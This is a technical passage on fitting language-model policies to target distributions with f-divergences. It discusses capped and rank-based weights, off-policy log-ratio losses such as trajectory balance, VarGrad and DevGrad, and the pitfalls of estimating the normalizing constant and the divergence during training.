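With the cap at c = 2, the pseudo-rewards in the three-text example are 0.5, 0.75 and 2. The cap reduces their variance from 1.79 to 0.20 and the expected change in C's parameter from 0.40 to 0.13. The variance and the square of the expected change both fall by a factor of about nine, so the cap hardly improves the signal-to-noise ratio in this example. It mainly prevents one text from moving the policy too far in a single step, but it also slows learning about C. The average pseudo-reward falls from 1 to 0.70, so the exact forward-KL baseline of 1 no longer applies.

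When the policy family does not contain the target, the cap also changes the optimum. A text that is 10 times too rare and one that is 10,000 times too rare then get the same weight in the gradient, so training does less to make the policy cover the second.

The cap must apply to w, not to the raw ratio P/π, which equals Z·w. In the example Z = 2, so a cap of 1.5 on P/π is a cap of 0.75 on w. The expected gradient then vanishes once every w exceeds 0.75. This happens, for instance, when the policy's probabilities are 0.46, 0.19 and 0.35, although its total variation distance from the target is still 0.15. Underestimating Z has the same effect. If the estimate is 23 times too small, as in many first batches of the "amazing" task, a cap of 10 on the estimated ratio is a cap of 0.43 on the true one.

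For the reverse KL, we can similarly impose a floor by replacing log w with max(log w, −c). This also corresponds to an f-divergence, and it keeps the pseudo-reward finite for texts that a filtered target excludes.

### Weights from ranks

A fixed cap requires the developer to choose c in advance, although the spread of w changes during training. Wang and colleagues instead derive the weights from the ranking of the ratios in each batch. They were concerned with fat-tailed ratios, whose probability of exceeding t falls only as t^(−k). The mean of w^m is then infinite for m > k. For example, if the target is a normal distribution with standard deviation 2 and the approximation has standard deviation 1, k is 4/3 and the variance of w is infinite.

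One method weights each sample by the inverse of the fraction of the batch whose ratios are at least as large as its own, then divides the weights by their sum. In a batch of n samples without ties, the largest ratio gets a weight of n before this division, the second largest n/2 and the third n/3. With 258 samples, the sample with the largest ratio gets 16% of the total weight, however large that ratio is. The weights still increase with the ratio, so each step corresponds to some f-divergence, which changes from batch to batch.

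In a batch of seven A's, two B's and one C, each A has weight 1, each B has weight 3.33 and the C has weight 10. C receives 42% of the total weight, compared with 50% under the forward KL, and the two B's together receive 28% instead of 15%. The ranking does not reflect how far C is underproduced relative to B, or that B is overproduced.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Bayesian neural networks and on soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm for continuous control, where it outperformed the usual divergences. They mainly used reparameterized gradients, which differentiate through the sampled value. Here each weight multiplies the derivative of log(p/π) with respect to the sample, which is zero when the approximation matches the target.

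Tokens are discrete, so language models have to use the score, which does not vanish at the target. Even when the ratios in a batch are nearly equal, such as 0.999, 1.000 and 1.001, the rank weights are 1, 1.5 and 3. The noise therefore persists near the target, as it does for total variation.

### Intermediate values of α

Another option is to flatten the ratios by choosing α between 0 and 1. Up to a constant, the pseudo-reward is then proportional to w^(1−α), which has a smaller spread than w. If log w is normal with variance v, the effective share of a batch weighted by w^(1−α) is exp(−(1−α)²·v). The table shows this share when v grows by log 1.05 per token, as in the earlier example.

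| α | 40 tokens | 500 tokens | 5,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward KL) | 14% | 2.5×10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻¹⁰⁶ |
| 0.5 | 61% | 0.2% | 3×10⁻²⁷ |
| 0.9 | 98% | 78% | 9% |

Moving α closer to 1 lets training handle greater lengths, but the share still falls exponentially. The drawback is that the objective becomes more like the reverse KL, which penalizes the model less for missing parts of the target.

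Geffner and Domke (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Unbiased Alpha Divergence Minimization*, proved a result of this kind for variational inference. It concerns the signal-to-noise ratio, defined as the squared length of the expected gradient divided by the expected squared length of its estimate. When the dimensions of the target and of the approximation are independent, each dimension on which the two distributions differ multiplies this ratio by a factor below one. The reverse KL is an exception, because the other dimensions do not affect its ratio.

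They give an example in which the target is a standard normal distribution in 128 dimensions and the approximation has twice its standard deviation. At α = 0.6 (0.4 in their notation, which runs in the opposite direction), the signal-to-noise ratio of one component is about 10⁻¹⁰. Matching the reverse KL's ratio of 1/3 would take about 4 billion samples per step. In their 128-dimensional experiments, the reverse KL converged in about 30 steps, but training with the other divergences barely progressed, even with 10,000 samples per step. Adam did not solve the problem.

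Some of these failures occurred despite low gradient variance, because the true gradient was even smaller. Low variance is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works, as the capped ratios above also illustrate.

These results concern reparameterized gradients, so they apply only partly to language models. If the tokens are independent and there is no baseline, the score-function estimate has the same product structure and therefore the same exponential decay. However, the reverse KL loses some of its advantage with this estimate, because the log-ratios of other tokens add noise to every token's coefficient. With independent tokens, this noise grows only linearly with length. Real tokens depend on one another, and a policy may differ from its target at only a few of them, so the decay can be much slower than in the table.

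### The bias of self-normalized weights

Self-normalized weights sum to one in each batch, so no text can contribute more than its own score. This avoids extreme steps, but estimating Z from the current batch introduces bias.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization*, Geffner and Domke (2021) measured how this bias affects the solution that training reaches. They fitted a normal distribution with one adjustable variance to a target whose variances ranged from about 0.2 to 10 across dimensions. In high dimensions, the forward KL is smallest at a variance of about 5.1 and the reverse KL at about 2.5. With 10 dimensions and at least 100 samples per step, training recovered the forward-KL optimum almost exactly. With 100 or 1,000 dimensions, it ended much closer to the reverse-KL optimum, even with 1,000 samples per step.

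At the start of training with 100 or more dimensions, the two largest weights made up almost the entire total, regardless of the number of samples. This concentration biased four of the five tested estimators towards the reverse KL in high dimensions, including one that multiplies self-normalized weights by scores, as DPG does when it estimates Z from the batch. The fifth was inaccurate even in low dimensions.

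The same pattern appeared in logistic regression. With 61 parameters, 100 samples per step were enough for a near-optimal fit, but with 120 parameters even 1,000 were not. The fitted means were correct, but the fitted spreads were too narrow.

Geffner and Domke consider this an appealing way to fail, since the method still minimizes a sensible divergence, but they know of no theoretical explanation for it. The failure defeats the purpose for a developer who chose the forward KL to cover the whole target, and the effective sample size may be the only sign of trouble. The experiments used normal approximations with at most a few hundred parameters, so it is unclear whether language models show the same bias.

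### Larger batches and a closer start

Larger batches reduce the noise without changing the objective, but the batch size needed grows exponentially with the forward KL. Increasing the batch from 258 to 2,048 texts compensates for only log 8 ≈ 2.1 additional units of forward KL. In the "Wikileaks" task, a batch would need 125,000 texts to contain one hit on average.

Starting closer to the target is more effective, because each unit of forward KL removed before training divides the required number of samples by e ≈ 2.7. A developer can first fine-tune the policy on passing texts while leaving the base model in the definition of P unchanged. If this raises the share of texts with "Wikileaks" to 1% and preserves their relative proportions, w falls from 125,000 to 100 and a batch of 258 contains two or three such texts on average.

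In practice the proportions of passing texts will change. For a filtered target, w is at most 1/Z at the base model, which is 125,000 here, but this limit does not hold for a fine-tuned policy. If the collection lacks some kind of passing text, fine-tuning may make that kind even rarer and raise its w above 125,000. Sampling the collection from the base model would preserve the proportions, but getting a thousand texts with "Wikileaks" would take about 125 million samples.

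For a tilted target, the developer can instead approach the target by lowering β in stages. In the 500-token example with the base model as the starting policy, training first with twice the final β splits the path into two stages. Each stage has a forward KL of 3.05 instead of 12.2 and a threshold of about 21 samples instead of 200,000. The gain is large because, for a normal log w, the KL grows with the square of the distance covered. The gain depends on the policy reaching the intermediate target, since any part of that target the policy misses in the first stage will have a large w in the second.

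## Training on samples from an older or different model

The formulas so far assume that every batch comes from the current policy. Each parameter update changes the policy, so this requires new samples for every step. Reusing a batch for several updates is often more efficient, as is letting other machines generate texts with a copy of the policy that lags behind. A developer may also sample from a different proposal q that produces rare passing texts more often. Importance weights keep the expected gradient unchanged when using such samples, but they add noise. Losses on the log-ratio need no weights, but with samples from another model their gradient is no longer that of the divergence.

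### Weighting by p/q

For the forward KL, the importance weight π(x)/q(x) multiplies a pseudo-reward of p(x)/π(x), so the policy's probability cancels:

∇KL(p‖π) = −E_q[(p(x)/q(x))·∇log π(x)]

The weight of a text therefore stays the same as long as q does. Parshakova and colleagues first tried DPG with samples from the current policy and found that it had difficulty converging, which they attribute partly to the constantly changing sampling distribution. They switched to a fixed q, which starts as a copy of the initial policy. After each round of updates, the current policy replaces q only if it has a lower perplexity than q on a validation set, meaning it predicts held-out strings better.

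This version worked much better, and they used it in all their reported experiments. Their target distributions over binary strings were simple enough to sample exactly by rejection, so they could compare DPG with maximum-likelihood training on those samples. Averaged over several settings, the cross-entropy of the DPG policies on test strings was only 0.4% to 1.9% higher than that of the models trained by maximum likelihood.

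A developer who writes down a target for GPT-2 usually has no held-out texts from it. Khalifa and colleagues therefore replaced the perplexity test with a comparison of forward KL divergences. In their KL-adaptive DPG, the policy replaces q when KL(p‖π) is estimated to be lower than KL(p‖q). The difference between the two is

KL(p‖π) − KL(p‖q) = (1/Z)·E_q[(P(x)/q(x))·log(q(x)/π(x))]

Z only scales this difference, so an error in Z cannot reverse the decision, although sampling noise can. The rule also suits importance weighting, which needs roughly exp(KL(p‖q)) samples, because each replacement of q lowers that number if the estimates are accurate.

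### Baselines under a proposal

Subtracting a constant baseline can now bias the gradient, because the score averages to zero only over the policy's own samples. Suppose a developer keeps q at the initial policy of the three-text example and subtracts 1 from each weight p/q. With a learning rate of 1, the expected parameter changes for A, B and C are p(x) − q(x), or −0.35, −0.05 and +0.40. These changes don't depend on the current policy, so training overshoots the target and ends with all the probability on C.

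Korbak and colleagues avoid this by weighting the baseline too. For the forward KL, they subtract π(x)/q(x) instead of 1. Its contribution to the gradient averages to zero under q:

E_q[(π(x)/q(x))·∇log π(x)] = Σₓ π(x)·∇log π(x) = 0

With the baseline, the coefficient of the score becomes (p(x) − π(x))/q(x), and the expected parameter changes in the example take the correct values, p(x) − π(x). In code that uses P, the coefficient is P(x)/q(x) − Z·π(x)/q(x). The coefficient is zero for every text once the policy matches the target, even if q is still far from it. Without the baseline, C would keep its weight of 5 until the developer replaced q, and the gradient estimate would stay noisy even after the policy matched the target. The same construction works for any divergence if the coefficient is (π(x)/q(x))·(R(x) − B), where R is a pseudo-reward and B is a constant.

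### Reusing samples with importance weights

The spread of π/q, like that of w, can grow exponentially with text length. Suppose tokens are independent and a few updates have changed the policy so little that each token multiplies 1 + χ²(π‖q) by only 1.001. The effective sample size of a batch is then 61% of its nominal size for 500-token texts and 0.7% for 5,000-token texts.

Importance weights also caused trouble in image generation. In *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026) trained a small policy to control a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many denoising steps. The policy chose settings at each step, such as how much fresh noise to add. The objective was an f-divergence between the sampler's intermediate images and real images with the same amount of noise. Every training sample required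 a complete run of the generator, so they used importance weights to reuse each run for several updates.

They describe this as theoretically sound but unstable, because the gradient estimates had high variance. They tried to reduce the variance by subtracting the batch mean, then adopted clipping from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Clipping limits the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once an update has pushed this ratio past the limit in the direction that lowers the loss, the action stops contributing to the gradient. This prevents large steps on samples from the old policy, but the expected step is no longer the exact gradient.

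The main text gives no measurements of the instability. Bourdrez and colleagues had to estimate their density ratios with a classifier, which may have added to the noise. For a language model with a known P, the weights would be exact up to Z.

### Squared error between log-probabilities

Let Δ(x) = log π(x) − log p(x), the logarithm of u(x). As noted for automatic differentiation, the loss ½·Δ(x)² has the gradient of the reverse KL if the samples come from the policy. With samples from q, the average loss is

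E_q[½·Δ(x)²]

It is never negative, and it is zero only if Δ(x) = 0 for every text that q can produce. So if q covers the target, the minimum is at π = p, however often q produces each text. Training becomes a regression problem in which the policy predicts the log-probability of each sampled text under the target.

The loss has no importance weight, so the developer does not need to know q(x). The batch could include texts from another company's model or from people, for which importance weighting would be impossible.

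The direction of the step does depend on q. In the three-text example, the expected parameter changes for A, B and C are −0.22, +0.02 and +0.20 with samples from the policy. If each text makes up a third of the samples, the changes are −0.38, −0.14 and +0.52. The second set lowers B's parameter instead of raising it, and is not the gradient of the reverse KL.

An error in log Z also matters more than before, because it averages out only over the policy's own samples. Suppose the developer trains on equal shares of A, B and C but leaves out log Z, so the loss compares log π with log P. No policy can reach zero loss, because the values of P sum to 2 rather than 1. The policy with the lowest loss has probabilities of about 0.36, 0.20 and 0.44, compared with 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50 for the target.

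### Trajectory balance, VarGrad and the Kimi losses

One solution is to learn log Z together with the policy. It comes from work on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which build an object such as a molecule step by step and aim to produce each object in proportion to its reward. Several sequences of steps can lead to the same molecule, so the method also needs a backward policy, which gives the probability of each sequence given the finished molecule. The trajectory balance loss, which Fawkes and Hartford credit to Malkin and colleagues (2022), is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides of this equation:

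Z·(probability of the steps) = reward·(backward probability of the steps)

A language model writes each text in only one way, from left to right, so the backward probability is 1. With P as the reward, the loss becomes

(log Z_φ + log π(x) − log P(x))²

where log Z_φ is a trainable number. For a fixed policy and samples from q, the best value of log Z_φ is the average of log(P(x)/π(x)) under q. If q is the policy itself, this average is log Z − KL(π‖p), which never exceeds log Z. In the example it is 0.31, compared with a true value of 0.69. With equal shares of A, B and C it is 0.90, so the lower bound holds only for the policy's own samples. As the policy approaches the target, both values approach 0.69.

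When the model responds to prompts, log Z_φ must depend on the prompt, and a small network like FlowRL's can predict it. VarGrad, which Richter and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no extra parameter because it replaces log Z_φ with the average of log(P(x)/π(x)) over the current batch. The loss is the variance of log π(x) − log P(x) within the batch. A batch of one text always has zero loss, so the method needs at least two responses per prompt.

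VarGrad treats the estimated constant as fixed when differentiating, so each score's coefficient is Δ minus the batch mean of Δ. When the samples come from the policy itself, this is the reverse-KL step with that mean as the baseline.

The developers of the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 used a related loss, which Fawkes and Hartford write as the average of

(β·log(π(x)/π_old(x)) + β·log Z − r(x))²

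Here π_old is the copy of the policy that generated the responses. The target is π_old tilted by the reward, so it changes whenever π_old is updated. The Kimi developers replace β·log Z with the average reward of the responses to the same prompt. This matches the VarGrad estimate exactly if the policy has not changed since it generated the responses, and approximately if β·log(π/π_old) is small. It also avoids a pass through the whole batch to compute the constant.

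Before the policy changes, each response's coefficient in the update is proportional to its reward minus the average reward, as in REINFORCE. Once the policy has changed, the log-ratio lowers the coefficient of responses that have become more probable and raises it for those that have become less probable. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025), which Fawkes and Hartford cite as a forerunner, also relied on the squared loss to separate text generation from policy training.

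### A loss for every f-divergence

The squared loss always belongs to the reverse KL. Fawkes and Hartford found the corresponding loss for any other f-divergence:

L_f(Δ) = ∫₀^Δ (f′(eᵗ) − f′(1)) dt

They first rescale f so that f″(1) = 1, which gives all the losses the same curvature near the target. Their proof has two parts, and both start from the slope of the loss, which is

L_f′(Δ) = f′(e^Δ) − f′(1)

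The first part concerns the policy's own samples. Since p is fixed, the gradient of Δ(x) is the score, and e^Δ is the ratio u = π/p. By the chain rule, automatic differentiation gives

∇L_f(Δ(x)) = (f′(π(x)/p(x)) − f′(1))·∇log π(x)

The gradient term containing the constant f′(1) averages to zero under the policy, so the expected gradient is that of the f-divergence. The constant is also a baseline that makes every coefficient zero when the policy equals the target.

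The second part shows that the minimum stays at the target when the samples come from another distribution. The second derivative of the loss L_f with respect to Δ is f″(e^Δ)·e^Δ, which is never negative because f is convex. L_f is therefore convex in Δ, and its slope is zero at Δ = 0, so its minimum is L_f(0) = 0. If f is strictly convex, L_f is zero only at Δ = 0. The average of L_f over samples from any q is then zero only if Δ = 0 for every text q can produce. L_f is generally not convex in the parameters of a neural network, so gradient descent may still fail to find the minimum.

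The table gives the loss for four members of the alpha family and its value for each text in the example. The last row is Pearson's chi-squared divergence, χ²(π‖p). Its arguments are in the opposite order to those of χ²(p‖π), which measures the variance of w.

| Divergence | α | L_f(Δ) | A (Δ = 0.69) | B (Δ = 0.29) | C (Δ = −1.61) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0 | Δ + e^(−Δ) − 1 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 2.39 |
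| Squared Hellinger | 0.5 | 2Δ + 4e^(−Δ/2) − 4 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 1.73 |
| Reverse KL | 1 | Δ²/2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 1.30 |
| Pearson | 2 | e^Δ − Δ − 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

Lower values of α penalize the underproduced text C more and the overproduced text A less. The slope of the forward-KL loss is 1 − w, so a rare text with w = 125,000 causes a very large step. The Hellinger loss reduces this problem but does not remove it, because by the paper's formula its slope grows like √w for underproduced texts and is bounded only for overproduced ones. The paper's appendix incorrectly describes the gradient as bounded for underproduced texts.

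Conversely, any strictly convex, differentiable loss ℓ(Δ) with its minimum at zero has a corresponding f-divergence with the same expected gradient on the policy's own samples. Its f satisfies f′(u) = ℓ′(log u) plus a constant, and is convex because f″(u) = ℓ″(log u)/u. The squared loss gives f(u) = u log u again. The Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out, gives a reverse KL whose log w has both a cap and a floor.

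### Fitting log Z to the batch

DevGrad extends VarGrad to these losses. Let D(x) = log π(x) − log P(x), which a developer can compute. For a batch of n texts, the estimate of log Z is the constant C that minimizes

(1/n)·Σᵢ L_f(D(xᵢ) + C)

The algorithm inserts this constant into the loss and holds it fixed when differentiating. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to C is zero, so the slopes L_f′(D(xᵢ) + C) sum to zero over the batch. These slopes are the coefficients of the scores, so fitting C also centres the coefficients.

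Since log p(x) = log P(x) − log Z, the true difference is Δ(x) = D(x) + log Z, so C estimates +log Z. Fawkes and Hartford use this sign in the definition and in their list of losses, but their appendix on variance mistakenly calls C an estimate of −log Z.

For the alpha family with α ≠ 1, setting the sum of the slopes to zero gives

log Ẑ = (1/(1 − α))·log((1/n)·Σᵢ (P(xᵢ)/π(xᵢ))^(1−α))

At α = 0, Ẑ is the average of P/π, which is the usual importance-sampling estimate of Z when the samples come from the policy. As α approaches 1, log Ẑ becomes the average of log(P/π), as in VarGrad, and its expected value is log Z − KL(π‖p). The next table shows Ẑ for the example, where Z = 2, with the texts in the policy's proportions and in equal proportions.

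| Divergence | Policy's proportions | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 2.00 | 4.17 |
| Squared Hellinger | 1.59 | 3.22 |
| Reverse KL | 1.37 | 2.47 |
| Pearson | 1.19 | 1.70 |

Only one of the eight values is correct, and a larger batch would not correct the others. For the alpha family, the errors in the first column change only the length of the expected step. In the second column, even the forward KL estimate is wrong, because importance sampling with texts sampled from q would have to average P/q instead of P/π. All the estimates agree once the policy matches the target.

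For the forward KL, the slope is 1 minus the ratio of P/π to its batch average. On the policy's own samples, DevGrad is therefore self-normalized importance sampling with a batch-mean baseline, and it has the same bias in small batches. For total variation, the loss is the absolute value of Δ and the fitted constant is the median of log(P/π). For Jensen–Shannon, the constant has no closed formula, so the program must find it numerically.

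### Tempering the loss

With a steep tilted target, the losses for divergences other than the reverse KL can overflow. Fawkes and Hartford give an example with rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.005. The factor exp(r/β) can then reach e²⁰⁰, or about 7×10⁸⁶, while the largest number in the usual 32-bit format is about 3×10³⁸. Capping the factor at e²⁰ would prevent the overflow, but all rewards above 0.1 would then give the same factor.

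Their tempered loss multiplies Δ by β before applying L_f:

(1/β)·L_f(β·Δ(x))

For a tilted target, β·Δ(x) equals β·log(π(x)/a(x)) − r(x) plus a constant, so the reward is not divided by β. The loss is still zero only at Δ = 0, so the minimum stays at the target. For the reverse KL, tempering only multiplies the loss by β, and using the average reward as the constant gives the Kimi loss.

For the other divergences, tempering changes which gradient training follows, even on the policy's own samples. The coefficient of the score is now L_f′(βΔ) = f′(u^β) − f′(1). In the alpha family, this belongs to the divergence with parameter

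α′ = 1 − β·(1 − α)

up to a factor of β. With β = 0.001, the tempered forward KL therefore follows the gradient of the divergence with α′ = 0.999, and the tempered Pearson divergence that of α′ = 1.001. They still differ noticeably from the reverse KL, because at this β a difference of 1 in reward corresponds to a difference of 1,000 in log w. But a policy trained with the tempered forward-KL loss does not minimize the forward KL along the way.

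### Experiments with the new losses

Fawkes and Hartford first tested the losses on a grid of 128 by 128 cells. The policy starts in one corner, moves one cell at a time along either axis, and can stop at any cell. The target is proportional to a reward that is about 2.5 in four small squares near the corners and 0.001 in most of the area between them. With the forward-KL and Hellinger losses, the policy found all four squares faster than with trajectory balance. With the Pearson loss, it got stuck at the first square it found. The trend was similar when the policy trained on its own samples. Since the losses share a minimum, the differences must come from what the policy explored during training.

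In a second test, they used SynFlowNet, a GFlowNet that assembles molecules from feasible chemical reactions. The task was to generate molecules in proportion to their predicted binding or activity for three proteins, with five random seeds per setting. Training was stable only with α close to 1, so they compared 0.75, 1 and 1.2. Setting α = 0.75 gave the most diverse molecules, and α = 1.2 led to a few molecules with high rewards. Raising α from 0.75 to 1.2 during training produced a larger share of high-reward molecules than trajectory balance in five of six comparisons.

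They also tuned a diffusion model of handwritten digits to produce only even or only odd digits. Trajectory balance produced too many 0s and 6s among the even digits, while other losses in the family produced a more balanced mix.

The language-model experiment used responses from a copy of the policy that was 50 updates old. The models were Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 7 billion, and the problems came from GSM8K and MATH. Each run lasted 300 steps with 512 responses per step, 16 for each problem, and each configuration had three seeds. The tempered DevGrad losses used β = 0.001 without clipping or importance weights.

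All of these losses trained stably. Standard GRPO did not work with this delay, so the baseline was an optimized version of PPO with clipping, which gave inconsistent results across models. These results support the claim that log-ratio losses tolerate old samples, but the PPO runs used default settings and had no KL penalty, so they differed from the log-ratio runs in their objective as well as in how they handled old samples.

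Models trained with the lower-α versions of the new losses kept more entropy (more varied responses) but earned somewhat less reward. The entropy differences also appeared on competition mathematics and medical questions outside the training data, though all the trained models scored very poorly on these questions. The paper presents most of these results as plots, without tables of final scores.

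A calculation suggests a reason for the trade-off that has little to do with covering more of the target. Assume that correct answers have reward 1 and wrong ones 0, and that the log-ratio between policy and reference is far below 1,000, so that multiplying it by β = 0.001 makes it negligible. All correct responses to a problem then get nearly the same coefficient, and so do all wrong ones. The gap between the two coefficients depends only on the share z of correct responses. For the reverse KL it is 1. For the tempered forward KL it is

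(e − 1)/(1 + z·(e − 1))

which falls from 1.72 for problems the model almost never solves to 0.63 for those it almost always solves. For the Pearson loss, the gap rises from 0.63 to 1.72. Under these assumptions, the choice of loss mainly determines how much hard problems count relative to easy ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the forward KL makes a policy spread its probability over different correct answers to the same problem.

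### When the shared minimum fails

The guarantee for samples from q assumes that the policy family is well-specified. Suppose the policy in the three-text example must give A and B the same probability. The best policy under the reverse KL then gives C a probability of 0.52. With the squared loss and the correct Z, this probability depends on the proposal. If A, B and C each make up a third of the samples, C gets 0.53. If 80% of the samples are A, 10% are B and 10% are C, it gets only 0.39, because the loss mostly measures the error on A. Training with importance weights would reach 0.52 in both cases, although it might need many more samples.

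The proposal must also cover the target, and a fitted or learned log Z makes gaps in coverage harder to notice. Suppose q produces only A and B, and the policy gives probabilities of 0.7 to A, 0.3 to B and 0 to a third output. The ratio between A and B is right, so the VarGrad and DevGrad losses are zero with Ẑ = 1, although the policy never produces half of the target. If the developer knew that Z = 2, the loss would be nonzero because A and B are each twice as probable as they should be. An older copy of a language model gives every text some probability, but the same problem arises when a kind of text is so rare that it never appears in the samples.

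Filtered targets violate another assumption because log P(x) is minus infinity for any text that fails the test, which makes L_f infinite for every divergence in the table. Developers can use a steep tilted target instead, as in the mathematics experiment.

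## Measuring the distance to the target during training

The training loss can be near zero even if the policy has not reached the target, because the samples may leave out part of the target. Developers therefore also estimate the divergence itself. The usual estimates average density ratios over a batch, so they can also miss the texts that contribute most to the divergence.

### Formulas for four divergences

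The formulas below use samples either from the policy π or from another proposal q. In the last two rows, w stands for P(x)/(Z·π(x)).

| Divergence | Samples from π | Samples from q |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | (1/Z)·E_π[(P/π)·log(P/π)] − log Z | (1/Z)·E_q[(P/q)·log(P/π)] − log Z |
| Reverse KL | log Z − E_π[log(P/π)] | log Z − E_q[(π/q)·log(P/π)] |
| Total variation | ½·E_π[abs(1 − w)] | ½·E_q[(π/q)·abs(1 − w)] |
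| Jensen–Shannon | E_π[w·log w − (1 + w)·log((1 + w)/2)] | E_q[(π/q)·(same expression)] |

Khalifa and colleagues give the formulas with q for the forward KL and total variation.

Z enters the reverse KL only through log Z, so if the estimate of Z is c times the true value, the reported reverse KL is off by exactly log c. In the three-text example, the true reverse KL is 0.382, but estimating Z as 1.11 instead of 2 gives −0.21, even with unlimited samples. A divergence can't be negative, so a negative value signals an error. An overestimate of Z can't be detected this way because it raises the reported value.

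In the forward KL, Z appears both as a divisor and in the logarithm. The same underestimate raises the reported value from 0.519 to 2.08. The size of this error also depends on the scale of P, which is arbitrary. Halving every value of P leaves the target unchanged, but with the same relative error in Z the formula would give 1.52 instead of 2.08. For total variation and Jensen–Shannon, Z is inside w, so an error in Z affects each text's contribution differently.

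### A batch that misses part of the target

Suppose a batch of nine texts contains seven A's, two B's and no C. About 39% of batches of nine contain no C, and the ratio of A's to B's in this one matches the policy's. The table compares the true divergences with the values from this batch, first with Z estimated from the batch and then with the correct Z. The Jensen–Shannon values are twice those given by the usual definition, as before.

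| Divergence | True value | Z from the batch (1.11) | Correct Z (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.519 | 0.016 | −0.626 |
| Reverse KL | 0.382 | 0.015 | 0.603 |
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.078 | 0.222 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.209 | 0.008 | 0.070 |

When Z is estimated from the batch itself, the measured distance reflects how well the policy matches the target among the texts in that batch. Of the policy's texts other than C, 78% are A and 22% are B, compared with 70% and 30% for the target, so the two look almost identical.

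The problem grows as the policy gets worse. Suppose training has reduced the probability of C to 0.001 and left A and B in the target's proportions, at 0.6993 and 0.2997. The forward KL is 2.76, the reverse KL 0.685 and the total variation distance 0.499. But 77% of batches of 258 texts contain no C, and in those batches P/π is the same for every text. All four estimates are then zero, so a policy that has lost half of the target's probability mass appears to have converged. A batch with one C gives a forward KL of 3.9, which a developer could dismiss as an outlier.

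Averaging over many batches removes most of the random error but leaves a bias when Z is estimated from each batch. The reverse-KL estimate is then the logarithm of the average P/π minus the average of log(P/π), which is never negative but is too low on average. For the original example policy, it averages about 0.3 with ten samples and 0.2 with four, compared with the true value of 0.382. A developer who samples four responses to each prompt keeps the four-sample bias even when averaging over thousands of prompts.

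### Estimating Z from other samples

A separate estimate of Z makes it possible to detect the loss of C even when the batch contains no samples of C. For the policy that has nearly stopped producing C, P/π is 1.001 for both A and B. With Z = 2, the reverse KL estimate is log 2 − log 1.001 = 0.69, which is almost right. The forward-KL formula gives −0.69, which shows that the batch is incomplete, because a KL divergence cannot be negative.

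The reverse KL reflects the loss here because its formula includes log Z, and the policy's texts account for only half of Z. However, the penalty is small. A policy that drops half of the target and otherwise matches it has a reverse KL of log 2, and one that drops 5% has a reverse KL of about 0.05. Even an accurate estimate of the reverse KL can therefore be low when the policy has completely lost some kind of text.

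Total variation also needs only the texts that the policy overproduces, if the developer writes it differently. Since w averages to 1 under the policy,

TV = E_π[max(0, 1 − w)]

This gives 0.4995 for the policy without C, again using only samples of A and B. Every term is between 0 and 1, so with a correct Z the standard error for 258 samples is at most 0.03, no matter how large some of the ratios are.

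The separate estimate of Z can be a running average over the whole of training. Khalifa and colleagues use such an average in their forward-KL estimates for the policy and the proposal. Early samples are particularly useful because they may include texts that the policy later stopped producing. Ten thousand samples from the original policy in the example contain about a thousand C's and determine Z to within about 1.3%. But the average can't include a kind of text that neither the base model nor any later policy has produced.

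Khalifa and colleagues also tested whether the choice of divergence matters when deciding whether to replace the proposal with the current policy. They trained GPT-2 to include "Vampire", "Paris" or "US", which appear in about one in 10,000, 1,000 and 100 of the base model's texts, respectively. Using total variation instead of the forward KL made little difference to the speed of convergence over 10,000 updates. Training converged much more slowly when the proposal was never replaced, especially for rare words. A rough estimate seems to work better for comparing the proposal with the policy than for measuring how far the policy still is from the target.

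### A broader proposal

The developer can draw evaluation samples from a broader distribution than the policy, for instance by sampling each text from the policy π or the base model a with equal probability. The probability of a text under this mixture is q(x) = ½π(x) + ½a(x), which the developer can compute by scoring the text with both models.

In the example, the mixture q of the original policy and the one that has nearly lost C produces C with probability 0.0505. Only about two in a million batches of 258 samples would then miss C. The largest value of P/q is about 20, compared with 1,000 for P/π. The weights in the reverse-KL formula also stay small, because π/q never exceeds 2. But the mixture produces a rare text only about half as often as the base model does. For a word that occurs eight times in a million texts, the base model is hardly a better source than the policy.

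### Exact samples from the target

For a filtered target, texts from the base model that pass the filter are exact samples from p. They give the forward KL without importance weights:

KL(p‖π) = E_p[log(P/π)] − log Z

The estimate now averages logarithms of ratios instead of the ratios. For the policy without C, the true forward KL is 2.76. A hundred exact samples estimate it with a standard error of about 0.35, compared with about 10 for a hundred policy samples and a known Z. Half of the exact samples are C's, so a moderate number of them is also very unlikely to miss C.

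Rejection also provides an estimate of Z. For example, with the 4,600 texts that Khalifa and colleagues kept in the "amazing" experiment, the pass rate has a relative error of about 1.5%, so log Z is accurate to about 0.015. The developer can reuse the collected texts to evaluate every checkpoint, as long as none of them are used for training.

Rejection sampling also works for a tilted target with a bounded reward. The developer keeps each base-model text with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. For the sentiment target of Go and colleagues, this probability is φ(x)¹⁰. When β is small or the feature is rare, the method rejects nearly all the texts and takes too much compute to be practical.

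### Bounds on log Z

Even one exact target sample can help to check an estimate of Z. For any unbiased estimate Ẑ, the average of log Ẑ is at most log Z. With a single policy sample, this lower bound and a corresponding upper bound are

E_π[log(P/π)] = log Z − KL(π‖p)

E_p[log(P/π)] = log Z + KL(p‖π)

In the example the bounds are 0.31 and 1.21, around the true value of 0.69. The gap between them, 0.90, is the sum of the two KL divergences, so a developer with exact samples can measure this sum without knowing Z.

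Using more samples tightens the bounds. The lower bound becomes the average logarithm of Ẑ over batches of K policy samples. The upper bound is computed the same way, except that an exact target sample replaces one of the K. With K = 10, the bounds are about 0.61 and 0.78. Combining them with the single-sample averages puts the reverse KL between about 0.3 and 0.5 and the forward KL between about 0.4 and 0.6. The smaller gap bounds the sum of the two KLs for an improved sampler, which draws K texts and picks one with probability proportional to its weight, and no longer measures the distance of the policy itself.

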